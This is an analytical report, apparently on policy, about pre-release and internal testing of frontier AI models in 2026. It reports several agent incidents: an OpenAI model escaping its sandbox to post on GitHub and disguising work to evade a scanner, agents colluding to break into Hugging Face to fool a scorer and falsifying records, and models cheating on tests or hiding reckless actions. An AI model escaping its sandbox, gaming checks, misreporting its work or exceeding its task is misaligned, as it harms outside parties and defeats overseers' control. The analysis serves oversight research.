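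These testing periods are shorter than testers say they need. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can use existing tests and basic attacks, but usually lack the time to design new tests, build software that gets the best performance out of the model, or rerun tests that failed. The paper assumes the same number of testers however long the testing lasts, so a larger team might get more done in three weeks.

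Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. METR got access to GPT-5 20 business days before its launch, but spent only three of those four weeks on the evaluation. None of the other times in the table reaches 20 days. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer tests can delay a release, and that the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the testers' version differs from the one customers get.

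### Haste in 2026

Anthropic admitted in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which it launched on 5 February 2026, that its staff had worked under time pressure and had used the model itself to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. A misaligned model could use such work to influence the measurement of its own abilities. Anthropic warned that teams short of time might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

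The company did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent goals of its own. This reasoning is a little circular, since that finding may have relied partly on tests the model had helped to repair.

The deadline also limited what outsiders could conclude. Apollo Research received checkpoints of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model ten days after the second. Apollo decided against giving a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken a long time to develop.

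Anthropic did some of the testing earlier, however. It tested many versions of Opus 4.6 during training, including helpful-only ones, and based its capability assessment on the highest score that any version achieved. It also published a separate report on sabotage risk on 10 February, five days after the launch. This delay was much shorter than OpenAI's with the GPT-4o system card, but staff who used the model internally were already exposed to the risk before the launch.

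In October 2026 David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic. The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the necessary care. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and trying to catch bad behaviour earlier in training, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*.

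Robinson, who was better placed than most to see how launches affect safety reports, mainly blames a culture of optimism about fixing problems as they arise, rather than the timing of the reporting duty. He wants AI companies to bring in expertise from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this critique "substantial and correct", according to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. If culture is the main cause, a company could rush a quarterly report too, though it would have less reason to, because a late report would not delay a product.

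In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a launch on safety grounds despite strong reasons to go ahead. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two more GPT-6 models a few weeks later. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) calls this pace breakneck. On 28 September, shortly before its developer conference, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model sometimes misreported what it had done and exceeded the scope of its tasks. Any pressure on the testers did not prevent them from finding serious faults, and the company acted on what they found.

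The cancellation also gives some support to Greenblatt's worry about where staff think risk begins. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, reportedly said that the company has a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). By 2024, OpenAI's rules already set a stricter limit for deploying models than for developing them. Under the scorecard published with the GPT-4o card, OpenAI could deploy a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower, but could keep developing one whose risk was "high".

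A stricter bar for release than for internal use makes sense for misuse, but less so for the faults OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, since an agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its actions is at least as worrying inside the company. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that the company will investigate the cause of the faults and train for better behaviour, while using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

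### When a short test is enough, and when a long one is not

Shorter testing is not necessarily worse. A company may have better tools or more testers than before, or the new model may differ little from one it has already studied. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that companies increasingly run evaluations throughout development instead of relying on a final check. A short test just before launch may therefore be the last part of a long process.

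METR used earlier knowledge in this way when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in two weeks. It checked whether the model fitted the established trend in AI capabilities, then projected the trend six months ahead and asked whether even those capabilities could cause the harms it was worried about. Two weeks can be enough for this because testers don't have to study the model from scratch. The method becomes much less reliable if capabilities suddenly depart from the trend.

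With GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, more time alone would probably not have solved METR's main problem. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a task takes a person if the model succeeds at it half the time. Sol kept cheating. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. As METR (2026) reports, the result depended almost entirely on how it treated such cases:

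- about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure
- about 71 hours if it left those attempts out, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It instead judged from the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. METR also wanted to know whether further training was teaching models to evade monitoring. It concluded that testers could not determine this through a traditional pre-release test of any length, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

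Evaluation methods also have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex.

To show that short tests are worse, researchers would need to compare how many serious faults short and long tests missed in similar models. The published testing times don't allow this, because companies don't report missed faults in a comparable way and the times cover only some of the testers. Apollo's decision on Opus 4.6 and the late discoveries about GPT-4 are more informative, since in both cases there is a specific reason to think time made a difference.

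Timing can matter even when a test is thorough. The British institute's earlier work on Anthropic's models led the company to change its defences, but the institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before that model's launch in September 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still find problems, but not in time to change the safeguards before launch. Haste may not have been the reason for the lack of access, since only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first. Still, a testing duty not tied to launch would lose the advantage of pre-launch review for every model.

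### The incentive to keep a model internal

A duty to test that applies only at release also makes it relatively cheaper not to release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has just finished a model that will be obsolete in 20 weeks. Using the model for its own research is worth \$40 million a week. Releasing it would bring in another \$100 million a week in sales but would also help rivals catch up, at a one-off cost to the developer of \$900 million. The law requires a test before release but none before internal use.

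| Length of test | Sales before the model is obsolete | Net gain from releasing | Gain from internal use | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | \$2,000 million | \$1,100 million | \$800 million | Release |
| 4 weeks | \$1,600 million | \$700 million | \$800 million | Release |
| 12 weeks | \$800 million | −\$100 million | \$800 million | Keep internal |

The developer gets the \$800 million from internal use in every case, so that sum doesn't affect the choice. With weekly sales $r$, a useful life of $T$ weeks, a test of $d$ weeks and a one-off cost of release $c$, releasing pays if

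$$r(T-d) > c, \quad \text{or} \quad d < T - \frac{c}{r}.$$

Here the limit is 20 − 9 = 11 weeks. A shorter test creates the pressure Greenblatt describes, because each extra day of testing costs the company about \$14 million in sales. If the test would take longer than 11 weeks, the company has no reason to hurry the testers, because it is better off keeping the model unreleased and avoiding the test.

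The limit falls quickly as competition speeds up. If the model were obsolete in 14 weeks instead of 20, the developer would keep it internal if testing took more than five weeks. Real frontier models can be replaced quickly. For example, Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5.

The incentive may be weaker in practice than the example suggests. A developer can run the test while it prepares the launch, and might then lose little or no revenue. Companies also want customers, investors and feedback from users, and the benefit to rivals may be much smaller than \$900 million. If sales are large compared with that benefit, the company won't give them up even to avoid a long test.

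The gains from internal use are substantial, though nobody outside the companies can reliably estimate their dollar value. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used for AI-written internal code a hundredfold in six months. A test that applied only at release would not have interrupted any of this work.

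There is no clear public case of a company keeping a model internal to avoid a test. OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, and Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of the danger of cyberattacks. In such cases, a high bar for release keeps a dangerous model away from the public. But an outsider would struggle to tell a cautious company from one avoiding tests, because both would be using a capable model without releasing it to the public.

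In November 2026 OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. These requirements will make it more attractive to keep models internal unless they also cover internal use, in which case OpenAI can't avoid them by cancelling a launch.

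## Anthropic's unreleased models in 2026

When a company releases no new models, outsiders cannot tell how far its internal models have advanced. Anthropic has twice given the public partial information about its internal models. It disclosed when its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, and in the autumn of 2026 it let METR study data on three later models that it had not released.

### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

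On 24 February 2026, nineteen days after launching Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and until then Opus 4.6 was the best Anthropic model that customers could buy. In April only the cybersecurity partners got access to Mythos Preview, so most customers had to wait longer.

Anthropic tested the model's alignment for 24 hours before giving it to staff. This was the company's first such review before an internal deployment, according to hugobowne's *Section 1*, a summary of the opening of the system card. The review was shorter than Anthropic's later 14-day wait. hugobowne's *Section 4a* adds that staff could not use the model in agentic tools, which let it take actions such as running code, until the review was over. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of how models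 work internally) ran about twelve lines of testing in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals.

The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic discovered later, while monitoring the model's internal use. The company described rare incidents in which the model took reckless, excessive measures to finish a difficult task set by a user. In a few cases, earlier versions also seemed to hide what they had done.

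A longer review might not have caught these incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic was most concerned about long-running work on networked systems, which was hard to test under pressure in advance. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic called the final model "greatly improved", though it did not think the reckless and deceptive behaviour was entirely gone. Testing only the final version would therefore have come after most of the severe incidents. Anthropic's own staff and systems were exposed to the worse versions, and monitoring protected them better than the initial review did.

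The April system card covers much more than that first day of testing. Anthropic measured the model's hacking ability on Cybench and CyberGym, two collections of security exercises, and on the Firefox 147 browser. Outside testers also ran their own tests. The full alignment assessment drew on reports from staff who had piloted the model and on automated monitoring of their sessions. Anthropic also looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

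Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model could, on its own, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, as hugobowne notes, so the public depended on Anthropic's discretion. Anthropic was concerned about what outsiders might do with the model, which gave it no reason to stop staff from using it. It often gave Mythos Preview wider permissions than earlier models, with less frequent human involvement.

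Anthropic's formal reporting was slower. The company updated its scaling policy on 24 February, the day its staff got access to Mythos Preview. Under the new policy, its periodic risk reports cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low for Opus 4.6 and any less capable model.

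METR (2026) published a review of that argument on 8 May. It agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic's report had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR also objected that the report overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research while people still did part of it. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using a stronger model than Opus 4.6 for ten weeks.

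### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Later in the year, METR examined that danger much more closely. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

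The data included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- records of computing power and efficiency in different kinds of training
- headcount, and which staff the company credited with particular advances
- the amount of code that staff produced and the money spent on running AI agents
- internal surveys, and forecasts of how a future model would perform

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. According to thezvi, Anthropic turned down a small number of requests that it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try out the unreleased models or ask to. METR's study is therefore an audit of the company's records and relies on Anthropic having measured its own models properly.

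The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames of three recent models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR placed unreleased models on its timeline by the date when most Anthropic employees could use them, which let it compare them with models that had a launch date.

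Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### How the index works

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is a capability index, meaning one score that combines many benchmarks so that researchers can compare models over time, even if the models did not all take the same tests. Epoch AI, the research group that designed the original, assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the distance between the model's capability $C$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D$:

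$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The method fits the capabilities and difficulties to all the known scores at once.

METR estimates that AECI scores for Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Stix and colleagues used a hypothetical doubling of the rate of progress to show how a company could make a year's worth of progress between six-monthly evaluations, and METR's estimate suggests that roughly this has happened at Anthropic.

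The interval understates the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models METR should include. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate could fall anywhere from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and weaken the case that Anthropic has sped up. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would mostly explain why its scores look different from theirs.

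### Why released models show less

The acceleration is much harder to see in a chart of only released models. Thezvi explains that someone looking at such a chart could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise the same rate of progress as before.

Anthropic's figures from the spring were consistent with the suspicion that Mythos Preview was a special case, perhaps because it was unusually large, and that progress would return to its earlier pace. The company fitted a straight line to the scores of eight models up to Opus 4.6 and found a gain of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released afterwards, was only 1.0 above, within the error of the old trend. But Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so its score did not show how fast the best models were improving.

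A rough calculation shows why one model could not settle the question. If progress became 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, scores would pull away from the old line by 0.9 × 13.6, or about 12 points a year. After six months they would be about 6 points above it, almost exactly where Mythos Preview was. A single jump of 6 points would put the model in the same place. The two explanations only come apart later:

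| Time since October 2025 | Points above the old line after a single jump | Points above the old line if progress is 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 6 |
| 9 months | 6 | 9 |
| 12 months | 6 | 12 |

Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 about nine to twelve months after October 2025, the period in which the predictions differ most. METR could see the models' scores, which were not public. The scores made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

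Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher, at 1.9, because it added newer unreleased models. The difference is well inside the confidence interval, so the added models matter more as evidence that the faster pace had lasted.

The delay before release could also distort a public chart. If Anthropic released every model exactly three months after staff got it, the public trend would have the same slope as the internal one but run three months late. If the delay grew by one month each year, the public trend would be about 8% flatter. A company that stopped releasing its best models would appear to have stopped making progress. A regulator who relies on public scores therefore sees an acceleration late, and may underestimate it if companies are holding models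 back for longer.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, had already found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI launched the first of these in September 2024. A better training method can speed up progress, so METR still had to ask what had caused the change at Anthropic.

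### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve the acceleration by increasing its training computation faster than before. It thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

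The 80% figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. METR calls it substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of preparation, so some experiments never happened, and that staff now tried far more ideas. People still mostly directed the research, and AI assisted them. METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

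Staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity in informal Slack polls. They said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

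Even an accurate productivity figure would be higher than the overall acceleration, because research also needs computing power for experiments. In a note from July 2026, a researcher at METR (2026) guessed that Anthropic's research and development would go twice as fast once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Suppose the overall speed-up $S$ depends on researchers' productivity $u$ as

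$$S = u^{a}.$$

The guess then implies $a = \ln 2 / \ln 3.5 \approx 0.55$. If researchers were 12 times as productive, the whole company would then be almost four times as fast, about twice what METR found. An AI contribution of 1.7 would require them to be only about 2.6 times as productive. The formula is crude, but it supports METR's decision not to take the polls literally.

The same note suggested that overall speed could double within the next year or so. The latest public statement available then was Anthropic's claim, in the Mythos Preview system card, that the speed-up was "well short of" a factor of two. Less than four months later, METR thought Anthropic was at or near a doubling.

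### The size of the gap

Jacob Brinton estimates that Anthropic's internal models have scored an average of about 5 AECI points higher than its public ones. The gap on a given date is the score of the best model employees could use minus the score of the best model the public could use. It opens when staff get a better model and closes when the company releases one equally good, and averaging over time smooths out these changes.

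Anthropic's spring figures suggest a gap of similar size after Opus 4.7 came out. The company's best public model was then 1.0 point above the old trend and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, a difference of a little under 5 points. The gap had been larger before that. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by about 6.5 to 8 points, depending on whether Anthropic dated Mythos Preview by its internal use or its announcement.

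The lead in time that a gap in points represents depends on how fast models are improving. At 13.6 points a year, 5 points is about four and a half months of progress. At 1.9 times that rate, it is about ten weeks. Faster progress also widens the gap that a fixed delay produces. A six-week delay produced a gap of about 1.6 points at the old rate and produces one of about 3 points at the new rate. A company that keeps the same release schedule while its research speeds up will internally use models that are further and further ahead of those available to the public.

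The lead in weeks may be more useful than the lead in points for deciding how often a developer should report. A ten-week lead would fit within a quarter, so a developer could start using a model internally and release it between two quarterly reports. An average is also a poor guide to the moments of greatest concern, just after staff receive a new model, when nobody has much experience with it.

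The gap in scores also does not reflect how intensively a company uses its models. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies run their models with far more computing power than ordinary users do. A company could therefore get much more done than its customers even if both had the same model.

### What benchmarks miss

AECI mostly measures tasks with clear instructions and a right answer that a computer or a grader can check, whereas much of a researcher's work is deciding which question to ask. METR is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to this broader work, and warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement.

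Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that its models get nearly everything right. This makes the index fragile, because under Epoch's formula a rise from 98% to 99% on a benchmark implies about 18 times as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 51%. A few mislabelled questions can therefore noticeably shift a strong model's estimated capability. Harder benchmarks would help, but someone has to keep making them as fast as the models improve.

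The apparent acceleration also depends on the starting period. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to a normal pace.

METR also gives reasons why its estimate may be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months. Automating more research tasks could speed up progress again, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the study.

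### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic had published its own view of the acceleration in its periodic risk report in August, saying that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

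METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it was not false, but readers were unlikely to guess from it that the company was so close to two and might already have passed it.

The difference matters because crossing a threshold has consequences under Anthropic's policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought these models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. After reading the November study, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

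Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's study, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a conclusion depended on them. It published a table listing the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

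METR's independence therefore matters a great deal, and METR disclosed some possible weaknesses in it. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

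Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

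The worry about a roadmap is reasonable, since a method that doubles the speed of one company's research would be valuable to its rivals. The worry is also convenient for Anthropic, which was about to go public and had a commercial interest in keeping the same details secret. Without seeing the redacted passages, nobody outside the company can tell which would have helped a competitor.

But McCandlish's argument only supports withholding the evidence from the public and other developers, not from a government body that can protect secrets. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena it. In November, METR could see the evidence because Anthropic had invited it in, and no outsider had a right to the same access for the company's next model.

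## OpenAI's unreleased models and the Hugging Face break-in

The public learned about two of OpenAI's unreleased models because of what the models did outside the company. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had published research results against instructions. The next day, it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Neither of the models mainly responsible for these incidents was available to customers.

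### The GitHub posting

In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. It had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited internal use under monitoring.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the model tried the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules instead, which required submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, should have prevented this, but the model worked for an hour until it got past the restriction, where earlier models had given up.

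OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. The result was harmless, but OpenAI couldn't take it back, and a dangerous method would have spread just as easily.

In another case, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted, and disguised part of its work to get past a security scanner. It stated this purpose in its reasoning and in comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that approving actions one at a time is not enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

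OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use. Staff wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When they replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before the July disclosure and had seen no serious circumvention since.

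Transformer treats the withdrawal as a case study in voluntary oversight. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a popular system "at expense to internal acceleration". OpenAI gave up a useful research tool for a time, though no law required it to. But Transformer found that the company had apparently waited at least ten weeks to disclose the posting, and had meanwhile advertised the model's mathematics without mentioning any misbehaviour. Nobody outside OpenAI could judge the new safeguards before staff resumed using the model.

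### From the first warnings to the break-in

In May and June, OpenAI was also training several research models that it did not intend to release. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Many copies of a model, called agents, worked on separate tasks at the same time, mostly without permission to communicate or use the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates:

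- 12 May: an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- 26 May: an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not know how significant the messages were.
- 4 July: heavy agent activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages.
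- 8 July: cybersecurity tests had resumed, and agents set up a new message board.
- 11 July: agents broke into Hugging Face, which cut them off two days later.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, before OpenAI had connected it to its own tests.
- 19 July: an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. By then agents had spent six days attacking the company's own network and had gained full control of a research cluster.
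- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its role, a day after discovering it.

The public disclosure came fairly quickly, ten days after the break-in. The delay inside the company was much longer, with more than six weeks between the first unintended internet access and the attack on Hugging Face. The public did not learn about the May warnings until August.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack, running code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtaining a limited amount of private data.

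About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. Neither was a helpful-only model, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred researchers from using it.

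### What the agents were after

In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that most were looking for something else.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the public ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked.

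METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were also looking for solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. An AI model classified the motives, and METR did not have time to check the results carefully.

The test encouraged cheating. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible.

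The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, but over 90% of those already active on the board joined in. METR found three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Many also ran experiments for the group that could make them fail their own tasks but might help others cheat.

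The agents in July seriously harmed an outside company but showed little sign of the scheming in Stix and colleagues' scenario. They were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. Still, about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The cases METR found were small trials, but evaluators depend on such records, and a more careful forgery would have been harder to find.

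METR's access was limited. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could study and could redact non-public information, though METR says that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Copies of Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. METR also acknowledged that some of its judgment calls reflected a wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators in future.

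According to The Decoder, METR called in July for broader investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the cause. Both were outside the scope of the August study. OpenAI examined the training and found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe off-limits systems had both become more common during a run that contributed to the research model.

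### Which trigger would have come in time

The table compares four possible triggers. It assumes that quarterly reports are due at the end of June and that incident reports are due within 15 days of discovery, the deadline in California's law.

| Trigger | GitHub posting, by about 11 May | Hugging Face break-in, 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Not due, because the model was unreleased | Never due for the research model; already past for GPT-5.6 Sol, which partners had from 26 June |
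| First internal use | Due in time, but OpenAI's existing tests missed the behaviour | Probably not due, because OpenAI was testing the model |
| Quarterly report | At least seven weeks late | Eleven days early, if it covered what one team saw in May |
| Incident report | Due only after the posting | About a month early, if it covered the internet access in May |

A release test may not prevent harm even when it finds the right problem, as the case of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. Before the attack, METR had found that Sol kept cheating on its tests, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Releasing it was defensible for a product with its safeguards switched on, but OpenAI then ran Sol without some of them.

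A check before internal use could have prevented the GitHub posting, but only if it had included very long tasks. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company should start with limited, monitored use and be ready to withdraw the model. Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview.

It is less clear whether such a check would have applied to the research model. OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained and used the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff also used it for ordinary work. annawang's proposed waiting period would not have prevented the break-in, because the proposal allows safety testing during the wait.

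An incident report had the best chance of giving a warning in time. If the fifteen-day reporting period had started on 26 May, the report would have been due on 10 June, a month before the attack. Writing it might also have brought the team's observations to the people who later handled the outage. But this would have required the reporting duty to cover near misses and the team to recognise one. If the period had started only with the security incident of 5 July, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion.

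Monitoring during training could have given an even earlier warning, since the unauthorised messages began during training on 12 May. For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of their written reasoning in all training runs and evaluations where they can use tools.

### When the evaluation is the source of the risk

The break-in complicates the case for earlier testing because it happened during a safety evaluation. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out what its models could do and which safeguards they needed, as advocates of earlier testing want developers to do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that it was as if a new airplane had crashed on a test flight and hit people who weren't even passengers.

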